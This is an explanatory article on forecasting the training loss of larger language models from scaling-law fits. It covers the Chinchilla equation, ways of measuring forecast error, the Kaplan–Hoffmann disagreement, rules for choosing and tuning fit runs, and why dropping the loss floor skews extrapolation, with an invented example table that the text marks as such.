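# Forecasting the training loss of larger models from scaling-law fits

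## What is forecast, from what data, and how error is measured

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers fit the equation to small training runs, then use it to forecast the loss of a larger run that is too expensive to repeat. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) says that the small models and the large one should normally belong to one family, with the same architecture and the same kind of training data, and differ only in size and number of training tokens.

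### Training runs, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. Training starts from random parameters and proceeds in steps. In each step, the computer feeds the model a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. According to its model card, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, from the open research team Marin, has 6.70 billion parameters and was trained on 6.96 billion tokens in 53,131 steps, or about 131,000 tokens per step.

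Loss is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in Marin's vocabulary would have a loss of ln(128,256), or about 11.8 nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the model gives the right token a probability of about 13.5% (as a geometric mean). No model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty about the next token that remains even when the true probabilities are known. Losses are comparable only when measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

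Three quantities describe the scale of a run: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, C ≈ 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, and about four more operations on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared this approximation with a fuller count for six models and found that the ratio between the two ranged from 0.99 to 1.10. For the Marin run, 6ND is 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the stated figure is 3 × 10²⁰.

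Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them, so its compute depends on its active parameters rather than its total. Sparsity is the share of parameters that are inactive for a given token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active, so its sparsity is about 88%. The standard scaling law has no term for sparsity, though some others do.

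Developers forecast the loss of larger models because training them is expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can usually train a very large model only once, so they need good settings beforehand. OpenAI likewise wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that extensive tuning at full scale was not feasible. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, put the cost of decisions based on these forecasts at hundreds of millions of dollars.

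A forecast can also change what a developer builds. DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. From more than 400 smaller runs, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times the data, would perform better for the same compute. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

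### The experiment table

The data are a list of finished runs. The invented figures below represent seven rows of a hypothetical table of 40 runs.

| Run | N (parameters) | D (tokens) | C ≈ 6ND (FLOPs) | Measured loss | Loss on the fitted curve | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.442 | 3.439 | Fit set |
| 2 | 100 million | 8 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.105 | 3.110 | Fit set |
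| 3 | 400 million | 8 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.809 | 2.806 | Fit set |
| 4 | 400 million | 32 billion | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.604 | 2.608 | Fit set |
| 5 | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.423 | 2.420 | Fit set (largest) |
| 6 | 800 million | 16 billion | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.586 | 2.589 | Held out |
| 7 | 6.4 billion | 128 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 2.201 | 2.185 | Held out |

The developer chooses the model size N and the amount of training data D before each run, which determines the compute C, and then measures the loss. The developer fits the curve to the runs marked "Fit set" and uses the held-out runs only to check it. A real table would also record the learning rate, batch size and other settings, since a badly tuned run has a higher loss than expected for its size and data.

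### The standard equation

The usual curve is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, the loss floor, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, but this is an interpretation because no run measures E. It is the level toward which the fitted curve flattens.

The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size. Even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. A sets the size of this shortfall, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. The third term, with B and β, is the corresponding loss added by finite training, because the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Together, the second and third terms make up the reducible loss.

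Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the equation to 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which they had reconstructed from a published figure, and obtained

L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The "fitted" column in the invented table uses these coefficients. Doubling N cuts the parameter penalty by about 21%, and doubling D cuts the data penalty by about 22%, whatever the starting point. Neither doubling changes the other penalty or the floor, so increasing model size without adding data soon brings little improvement.

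The equation omits batch size, learning rate and data quality, some of which other equations include. Its appeal is that it covers any pair of N and D. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a web summary of the refit, points out that this includes runs that deliberately depart from the best split of compute, such as a very long training run for a small model that will be cheap to serve.

### How the best loss falls with compute

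Suppose the budget C is fixed. Then D = C/(6N), and every extra parameter costs tokens. Raising N by a small percentage lowers the parameter penalty at a rate of αA/N^α and raises the data penalty at a rate of βB/D^β. The loss is lowest where the two rates balance:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, show that there is exactly one such point, because reducible loss along a fixed budget is a convex function of ln N, a single valley. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

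N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

So the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best D, which is C/(6N), grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Put these back into the two penalties. The first, A/N^α, falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The second, B/D^β, falls with exactly the same exponent, so their sum does too:

L_best(C) − E = H × C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

H is a constant that depends on the four coefficients A, B, α and β. With Besiroglu and colleagues' values, γ is 0.178, so increasing compute tenfold removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

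The same algebra gives the best number of tokens per parameter, D/N. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio changes as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). It is nearly constant when α and β are close, which is where the rule of thumb of roughly 20 tokens per parameter comes from.

### Fit error and forecast error

In the invented table, the curve passes within 0.005 nats of each of runs 1 to 5. These gaps are fit errors, or residuals, and they are small partly because the researcher chose the coefficients to make them small. The arithmetic of ordinary linear regression makes the residuals average zero, as OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model* explains, so a zero average is no evidence that the model is right.

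Runs 6 and 7 show forecast error because neither was used to fit the curve. Run 6 lies between the fitted runs in both size and data, so predicting it is interpolation. The curve misses its loss by 0.003 nats. Run 7 used 16 times the compute of run 5, so predicting it is extrapolation, with an extrapolation factor of 16. Its measured loss was 0.016 nats above the forecast. This is an under-prediction, meaning the model was worse than the developer expected.

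In real data too, fits are less accurate on larger held-out runs than on the runs used to fit them. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the standard equation to all the runs in one part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and got a good match, even at the largest budgets. When they fitted only the low-compute runs, leaving a 50-fold gap in compute up to the largest held-out runs, the held-out predictions were visibly worse, and wider gaps made them worse still. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar comparison in numbers, using its own equation, which also covers repeated data. A fit to models of 14 and 30 million parameters had a typical error of 0.048 in log loss (about 5%) on its own runs and 0.079 (about 8%) on held-out models of 60 to 600 million parameters.

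A forecast can be accurate even for models much larger than those in the fit. The particle-physics models in *Predict before you train* (2026) used up to 113 times the compute of the largest fitted run, yet all five measured losses came within 0.66% of the forecast. But extrapolating further magnifies any error in the slope. If two curves agree at the largest fitted run but their compute exponents differ by 0.01, their reducible losses differ by 4.7% at 100 times that run's compute and by 9.6% at 10,000 times. Noise in a small table of runs could easily hide such a difference in exponents.

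### Three ways to state an error

The simplest measure, used by Choshen and colleagues, is the error as a percentage of total loss. It does not require fitting the floor, the part of the loss that remains at any scale. But because the floor makes up most of the total, a poor forecast can still have a small percentage error.

Chinchilla's own dimensions show by how much. With N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients give

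- a parameter penalty of 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 = 0.0815
- a data penalty of 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 = 0.0752
- a predicted loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974 nats

Only 0.157 nats of the 1.97-nat total loss, about 8%, is reducible. An error of 1% of total loss is 0.0197 nats, or 12.6% of the reducible part. The second measure, error as a percentage of reducible loss, is therefore much stricter.

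The third measure expresses the error in terms of compute. Since reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−γ), the compute needed to reach reducible loss R is proportional to R^(−1/γ). For a forecast R₁ and a measured value R₂, the compute-equivalent error is the factor (R₂/R₁)^(1/γ), or its reciprocal if the factor is below one. Here 1/γ is about 5.6, so a 1% error in reducible loss corresponds to an error of nearly 6% in compute.

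| Error in total loss | In nats | Share of reducible loss | Compute factor if the loss is higher than forecast | Compute factor if it is lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.0039 | 2.5% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1% | 0.0197 | 12.6% | 1.95 | 2.13 |
| 4% | 0.0790 | 50% | 9.9 | 51 |

The error in the top row is close to the one Marin reports for the forecast of its largest Delphi run, and even that is equivalent to about 15% of the compute. The bottom row shows a 4% error, which Choshen and colleagues concluded is about the best accuracy to expect or require. They surveyed published comparisons and found no widely adopted change to a model that rested on a loss difference of less than 4%. They also noted that repeat runs of one architecture can differ by up to 3.5%. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the 4% standard looks far too loose, because a run whose loss was 4% above its forecast would only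 match a well-planned run with a tenth of the compute.

The compute equivalent of a given percentage error in loss also depends on scale. The forecast for run 7 in the invented table was off by 0.7%, which at that run's size is equivalent to a factor of 1.27 in compute. At Chinchilla's size, the same percentage error is equivalent to a factor of 1.6, because less of the loss is reducible.

Researchers also use compute in this way outside forecasting. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain of a new training method as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match an older one. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm from repeated documents by inverting a fitted curve, as above. The most damaging repetition raised loss by only 2 to 4%, but that was equivalent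 to wasting 19 to 33% of the compute. A given rise in loss corresponds to a smaller change in compute here than in the table because the models were small, with losses well above the floor, and the fitted curve was steeper, with an exponent of 0.317.

The accuracy of the conversion depends on the fitted floor, E. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E at about 1.8, with a standard error of 0.03. That error is a fifth of the reducible loss in the example. If E moves by one standard error in either direction while the predicted loss and the exponent stay fixed, the factor for a 1% miss on the high side changes from 1.95 to about 1.8 or 2.3. The formula also assumes that compute is split optimally between parameters and data. Chinchilla nearly satisfies this assumption, since the optimum under the refitted equation for the same budget is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. For a small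 model with a very long training run, the factor has to be calculated from the full equation in N and D.

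## Choosing which runs go into the fit

If the runs in the fit set differ in anything besides model size N and training tokens D, that difference can change the fitted coefficients for size and data and distort the forecast. This happens, for example, when the developer tunes the large models better than the small ones. The fit error may not reveal the problem. Such distortions led to the best-known disagreement in the field, in which two groups studied similar models and gave very different advice on how large a model should be.

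### The Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreement

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) included a rule for splitting a compute budget C between model size and training tokens. The best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.50. With a thousand times more compute, the best model is 155 times larger and trains on 6.5 times more tokens under Kaplan's rule, while both grow about 32 times under Hoffmann's. Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for their training data according to Hoffmann's analysis.

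Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup at the start of a run and then lower it gradually, which is called decay. Kaplan and colleagues had not matched the decay to the length of each run.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. For each of 12 compute budgets, they estimated which model size gave the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to those sizes. They began with settings close to Kaplan's and corrected them step by step.

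| Setup | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

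The exponent in the first row is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured directly. Their better-known 0.73 includes an estimated correction for batch size. The last row has the corrected count and warmup but a constant learning rate again.

How parameters and compute were counted made the largest difference to the exponent, 0.13 to 0.17. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the head, the last layer, which turns vectors into probabilities. Leaving out the head hid about 10% of the compute of the larger models and about 90% of that of the smallest, which steepens the fitted line. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5, so that 1,000 times the compute calls for 32 times the parameters. If the count misses nine-tenths of both for the smallest model and almost nothing for the largest, compute appears to grow 10,000-fold and parameters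 316-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.625.

The warmup accounted for another 0.10. In Kaplan's setup, it lasted about 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. At low compute budgets, the optimal number of training tokens for a small model was close to or below that, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient to get past the warmup. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to each model's parameter count.

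Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, Hoffmann's explanation, lowered the exponent by only 0.03. Tuning the optimizer lowered it by 0.09 to 0.10 compared with the warmup correction alone. Kaplan's batches of 524,288 tokens had left the best small models with only a few hundred training steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, along with β2, which controls how long the optimizer averages over past steps. With these settings, the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

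The same faults also affect a loss forecast. The long warmup and the untuned settings each added as much as 0.5 nats to the loss at the smallest budgets, but very little at the largest. A curve fitted to such runs is too steep and predicts too low a loss for a large model. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients can be used to calculate the losses of two well-planned runs of 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. If poor tuning raises the smaller run's loss by 0.1 nats, a power law through the two points, with the floor held fixed, predicts a loss at 10²² FLOPs that is 0.018 nats too low, an error equivalent to a factor of 1.4 in compute.

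Only the tuned runs gave best losses that followed a power law with a floor and extrapolated well. Porian and colleagues tested the extrapolation with a 901-million-parameter model at about three times the largest compute budget in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the trend. However, the curve of best loss against compute under Kaplan's settings was almost the same as the fully corrected one, because the losses were too high and the compute count was too low, and these errors nearly cancelled. A plausible loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the runs behind it are sound.

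Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also attributed the disagreement to how parameters were counted, but relied mainly on algebra. If M is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, the total in Hoffmann's models is close to M + 47,491 × M^(1/3), so embeddings make up half of the total when M is about 10 million. Pearce and Song put this relation into the standard equation and simulated models over Kaplan's range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. The best size then grew with compute with an exponent of 0.78 under Besiroglu's coefficients and 0.74 under Hoffmann's original ones. With all parameters counted, the same coefficients give 0.51 and 0.46. They also trained five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and obtained exponents of 0.49 with all parameters and 0.74 without embeddings. Changing the learning-rate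 schedule had less effect.

The two studies disagree about how much the counting explains, and Porian and colleagues' account is the more complete one. In their runs, which were about the scale of Kaplan's, the exponent was still 0.70 after they corrected the count. They also reproduced the 0.73 figure (they got 0.717) by tuning the optimizer while keeping the old count and the long warmup. Pearce and Song did not examine warmup, and their trained models used about a thousandth of the compute. Their simulation also includes models with fewer than a thousand non-embedding parameters, whose parameters are mostly embeddings, which probably exaggerates the share due to counting.

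### How to count parameters

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no explanation in 15 of them of how parameters or compute were counted. They also refitted the standard equation under different choices on three sets of runs: Hoffmann's (as reconstructed by Besiroglu and colleagues), Porian's, and their own, with models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. On Porian's data, leaving embeddings out of N changed the fitted law substantially, and the gap widened with scale. Leaving them out of C, or approximating C as 6ND, made almost no difference.

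Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are less strict about how to count. They tried six methods on models as small as 4 million parameters, and every one gave a reasonable law.

These results are compatible, because Li and colleagues studied the best model size, while Lourie and colleagues studied the loss. The loss is much less sensitive because it changes very little near the best split of compute. At Chinchilla's budget, Besiroglu's coefficients imply that training a model of twice the best size on half the data adds only 0.005 nats to the loss. A fit can therefore get the best size wrong by a factor of two and still forecast the loss well. For a loss forecast, the main requirement is to count parameters the same way for every run, including the target. Pearce and Song recommend counting total parameters. Lourie and colleagues leave out the embedding layer but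 include the head and an allowance for attention (the part of the network that compares tokens with one another), which makes C = 6ND exact.

### Tuning at each size

Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Lourie and colleagues argue that tuning them matters more than anything else in a fit to small models. They fitted the standard equation to models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions along the way, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they tried random combinations of seven hyperparameters, with more than 800 combinations at each of the four fitted sizes and 64 at the largest size. They fitted only the lowest loss for each pair of N and D.

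They then repeated the fit with smaller random searches. The table shows their results alongside the chance that a search includes at least one configuration within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss. These chances follow from their finding that 7.9% of random configurations came that close at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million.

| Configurations per size | Chance at 4 million parameters | Chance at 134 million | Resulting fit |
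|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% | No visible law |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | 99.5% | Almost 100% | Clear law, weak extrapolation |
| 256 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Accurate law |

A margin of 0.1 bits is loose for a precise forecast, so 64 configurations were still too few. The best fit had a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character on the 268-million-parameter models.

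Lourie and colleagues also derive how fast a random search improves, ignoring random variation between runs. The gap between the best of M runs and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which the settings affect the loss. If 100 runs are enough when γ is 2, about 14 are enough when γ is 1, and about 860 are needed when γ is 3. In their experiments γ fell toward 1 as models grew, so small models need the most runs. Those runs take little compute. One run at a billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 at 4 million. The search matters most at the two ends of the size range, where an error in the measured loss changes the forecast most.

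Li and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice. In their refits, choosing the best learning rate for each pair of N and D gave a less stable law than using one rate throughout, so they recommend a fixed rate or one set by a formula. But they tried only a few learning rates, spaced about a factor of two apart, and did not tune the other hyperparameters. They suspect that each model missed its optimum by a different amount, which added noise. Lourie and colleagues' results with 4 and 16 configurations are consistent with that explanation. Li and colleagues also judged their fits by stability and closeness to Hoffmann's law, without testing them on larger held-out runs. Lourie and colleagues did run that test, so their result is stronger evidence for forecasting.

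A formula for setting batch size and learning rate can be a good compromise if it comes from a proper search. Porian and colleagues tuned models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws for the best batch size and learning rate, and used these to set both for the larger models. The search took 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, somewhat more than the 1.5 × 10²⁰ for one of their scaling experiments. They later concluded that tuning only models of up to 57 million parameters would have given similar settings with about a fourteenth of the search compute.

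A single fixed setting is riskier because the best value changes with model size. In Li and colleagues' runs, the best learning rate was 0.004 for the 12-million-parameter models and 0.001 for the billion-parameter models. Using either rate for every size raises the loss at the other end of the range. A fit may have this problem if the best learning rate is at the edge of the range searched, or if it changes steadily with size while the developer trains every model at the same rate.

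### Learning-rate decay and intermediate checkpoints

In Lourie and colleagues' forecasts, tuning separately for each pair of N and D, instead of taking the single best run at each size, halved the squared error on the 268-million-parameter models. Decaying the learning rate cut it by 98%. Porian and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's exponent without any decay, but they were estimating the best model size rather than forecasting loss. In their measurements, decay clearly lowered the loss, and the benefit grew with compute. A developer who fits undecayed small runs and then decays the large one should expect the forecast loss to be too high.

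Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, supply many rows of data per run instead of one, but they are not equivalent to the ends of shorter runs. Halfway through a run planned for 100 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than at the end of a run planned for 50 billion. Treating the two as the same makes short training look worse than it is.

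Choshen and colleagues recommend including losses from intermediate checkpoints in the fit. They collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, predicting the loss of the largest model in each family from the others. Fits that used checkpoints from most of training had much lower errors than fits that used only the end. However, checkpoints from the beginning of training made the fits worse, because loss often spikes there. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, the error was above 15% with all checkpoints and fell to 4–10% when checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens were excluded. Excluding fewer tokens gave noisier results, and excluding more changed little.

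Their test somewhat favoured checkpoints, because the target losses included several late checkpoints of the largest model as well as its final state. Li and colleagues found less consistent benefits when they compared fitting final losses alone with fitting all checkpoints, or only those after the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training. Including checkpoints sometimes made the fit more stable, but the effect depended on other choices.

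Lourie and colleagues avoid the problem by decaying the learning rate from every checkpoint. They train each model at a constant learning rate and save it at eight evenly spaced points. From each point they start a separate branch, which extends the training so far by 25% and lowers the learning rate almost to zero. This produces eight decayed models of different training lengths, using about 2.1 times the compute of the main run in total. Training the eight separately would use about 5.6 times as much as the main run.

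They still discarded the two shortest lengths because the equation fitted short runs poorly. For small models, choosing the cutoff by quality of fit is more useful than Choshen's cutoff of 10 billion tokens, since a 34-million-parameter model in this experiment trained on only about a billion tokens. A cluster of large positive residuals among the shortest runs indicates that the cutoff is too early.

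### Smallest and largest models

Lourie and colleagues cite the survey by Li and colleagues as evidence that laws built on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable. In that survey, Li and colleagues refitted using only the models up to about 100 million parameters, and the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters shifted greatly.

Poor tuning may well explain much of that shift. Li and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens at every model size, twice the batch size that Porian and colleagues found too large for small models, and trained some of their 12-million-parameter models for only 100 steps. With careful tuning, Lourie and colleagues accurately forecast the loss of 268-million-parameter models from models with at most 34 million parameters, an extrapolation factor of about 64.

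Fits to small models become less reliable as they are extrapolated further. When Lourie and colleagues compared fits to independent samples of runs at the same four small sizes, the curves were similar near the data but had widely different floors. Far from the data, the forecast depends mainly on the floor, so these fits could not determine the loss of a very large model. Small, well-tuned models are enough to forecast loss at 10 to 100 times their compute. Forecasting at thousands of times their compute requires adding larger models to the fit, because their losses are close enough to the floor to help estimate it.

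Researchers have not agreed on a minimum size for the largest model in a fit. Only 13 of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey cover models above 2 billion parameters. Choshen and colleagues found that models closer in size to the target usually gave better predictions, though the effect was neither strong nor consistent. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, fits to the four smallest models predicted the largest model's loss with an error below 10%. In Pythia, the smallest models were not predictive, but fits to the others could predict the loss of a model 34 times larger.

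Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" and prefer adding more models to just using larger ones, because one unusual run can distort a fit based on only a few. They also tried predicting loss from a single model size, borrowing the size coefficients from another model family. For OLMo, they used 1-billion-parameter models to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. For OPT's 175-billion-parameter model, the error was 37% when they predicted from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and 15% when they used a 30-billion-parameter one. A developer with a larger budget can instead train the target model for about 30% of its planned length and extrapolate only in the number of training tokens.

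This advice suits rough comparisons, since its error figures are mostly between 4% and 15% of total loss. A forecast accurate to half a percent needs more than five runs and much tighter control over how they differ.

### Range of tokens per parameter

If every run in the fit set has 20 tokens per parameter, the parameter count N and token count D always rise together, and the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. The curve may still forecast the loss of a larger model trained at the same ratio, but it cannot be used to forecast loss at any other ratio.

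A fit to runs with only low or only high ratios of tokens to parameters can place the best ratio inside that range. Li and colleagues refitted the equation to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and then to runs with at least 22, leaving out the usual rule of thumb of 20. Above 10²² FLOPs, the first fit put the best ratio below 18 and the second put it above 22. The researchers therefore recommend a wide range of ratios at each compute budget.

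The spread also needs runs in the middle. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard equation makes its largest errors, up to several percent, where N and D are most out of balance. The paper tested a low-compute design that keeps only the edges of the grid, with small models trained on every amount of data and models of every size trained on little data. The table gives the average error on runs larger than the fit set in both N and D. Farseer is an existing collection of runs, and SK-Grid is the paper's own. The coupled equation has one extra exponent, which lets the benefit of more data depend on model size.

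| Data | Equation | Error, full grid | Error, cheap edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Standard | 2.46% | 9.82% |
| Farseer | Coupled | 2.31% | 1.51% |
| SK-Grid | Standard | 5.17% | 14.63% |
| SK-Grid | Coupled | 0.70% | 1.15% |

The runs on the grid's edges used about a tenth of the full grid's compute for Farseer and a fifth for SK-Grid. The coupled equation forecasts well from these runs alone, but the standard equation forecasts badly. A developer who uses the standard equation should include runs near the target's ratio and check whether the residuals have opposite signs at the lowest and highest ratios.

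### Repeated seeds and outliers

Two runs with identical settings can end with different losses because the random seed determines the initial parameters and often the order of the data. Choshen and colleagues put this variation at 3.5%, which is probably far too high for a carefully controlled set of runs. On SK-Grid, Videau and colleagues' coupled equation predicted randomly held-out runs with an average error of 0.33%, which would be impossible if seeds typically changed the loss by several percent.

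Choshen and colleagues advise against repeating every run. Training a new model size is usually more useful, because it adds information about scale as well as a new seed. A few repeats at one small size are still worthwhile because they measure the noise. Averaging them into one row keeps that size from counting several times in the fit. Lourie and colleagues fixed all their seeds, which makes configurations easier to compare but leaves the variation between seeds unmeasured. Taking the best of hundreds of runs may also favour lucky ones, particularly at small sizes, where the search is largest.

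Outliers are harder to handle. In Choshen and colleagues' data, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was such an outlier that including it made some forecasts worse. Cross-validation, which leaves out each run in turn and predicts it from the rest, did not identify such models. Researchers often remove suspect points anyway. Li and colleagues list studies that dropped the smallest models, early checkpoints or runs with poor results. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five of their 245 reconstructed runs.

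A crash, a software error or a loss spike that never recovered is a good reason to exclude a run, because the developer can identify it from the training log without looking at the fitted curve. Excluding a run because it lies far from the curve is a bad idea, since the equation may be wrong in that region and removing the run hides the evidence.

### A procedure to write down before fitting

Researchers seldom report all of these choices. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 describe the training setup, 29 describe the evaluation, and only 17 provide losses or checkpoints that others could use to redo the fit. Li and colleagues propose a four-part checklist covering the equation, the training setup, the collection of losses and the fitting method. Its items on the choice of runs include the number and sizes of the models, the data each was trained on, the method of counting,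 the choice of hyperparameters, the checkpoints used and any points dropped.

A developer can turn these questions into rules and date them before fitting any curve:

1. State the target's N, D, architecture, data and learning-rate schedule. Admit only runs that match it in everything except scale and the hyperparameters that change with scale. For a mixture-of-experts model, also state which sparsity levels to include.
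2. Choose one way of counting parameters and compute, with the head included, and apply it to every run and to the target.
3. Set the smallest and largest model sizes and calculate the extrapolation factor. Plan for at least five sizes.
4. Set a range of tokens per parameter that extends well to both sides of the target's ratio, with some runs close to it.
5. Tune the hyperparameters at each size, most widely for the smallest models, or use a formula that comes from such a search. Exclude any size whose best setting lies at the edge of the search.
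6. Use losses measured after full decay. If undecayed checkpoints are unavoidable, mark them in the table and fit once with them and once without.
7. Fix a cutoff for short training, such as the first quarter of the longest run at each size, and exclude everything before the end of warmup.
8. Repeat one cheap run with several seeds to measure the noise, and enter the average as one row.
9. List the faults that justify exclusion, such as a crash or an unrecovered loss spike. Keep every excluded run in the experiment table with the reason beside it, and report the forecast with and without those runs that have a usable final loss.

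## Choosing the equation to extrapolate

Two equations can match every run in the fit set to within a fraction of a percent and still forecast very different losses for a run with a thousand times the compute. For example, leaving out the loss floor E barely changes the fit but makes a distant forecast far too low.

### The same five runs with and without a floor

Suppose a developer trains five models with 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPs, each with the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. To make the right answer known, the losses here come from Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients, which give a power law with a floor:

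L(C) = 1.817 + 2,710 × C^(−0.1783)

A developer who assumes that there is no floor would fit a straight line to the logarithms of the same five losses and obtain

L(C) = 19.63 × C^(−0.04433)

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss with a floor | Loss without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²⁰ (fitted) | 2.553 | 2.548 |
| 1.8 × 10²⁰ (fitted) | 2.482 | 2.484 |
| 3.2 × 10²⁰ (fitted) | 2.417 | 2.422 |
| 5.6 × 10²⁰ (fitted) | 2.358 | 2.361 |
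| 1.0 × 10²¹ (fitted) | 2.306 | 2.301 |
| 10²² (10 times the largest) | 2.141 | 2.078 |
| 10²³ (100 times) | 2.032 | 1.876 |
| 10²⁴ (1,000 times) | 1.960 | 1.694 |

On the fitted runs, the two curves differ by at most about 0.005 nats, or 0.2%, which noise between runs could easily hide. At 10 times the compute, the forecast without a floor is 0.063 nats too low, an error equivalent to a factor of 3.4 in compute. At about 200 times, it drops below the floor, to a loss that no model in this example could reach.

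The pure power law under-predicts because it is a straight line on a plot of log loss against log compute, while any positive floor makes the true curve flatten. The slope of a power law with a floor equals its exponent times the reducible share of the loss, and that share shrinks with scale. In the example, this slope falls from 0.051 at the smallest run to 0.038 at the largest and 0.013 at 10²⁴ FLOPs, while the straight line's slope stays at 0.044. The fitted line crosses the curve twice within the range of the data and stays below it at larger scales. The only sign of this in the fit is a pattern in the residuals, with measured losses slightly above the line at both ends and slightly below it in the middle.

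### Equations without a floor

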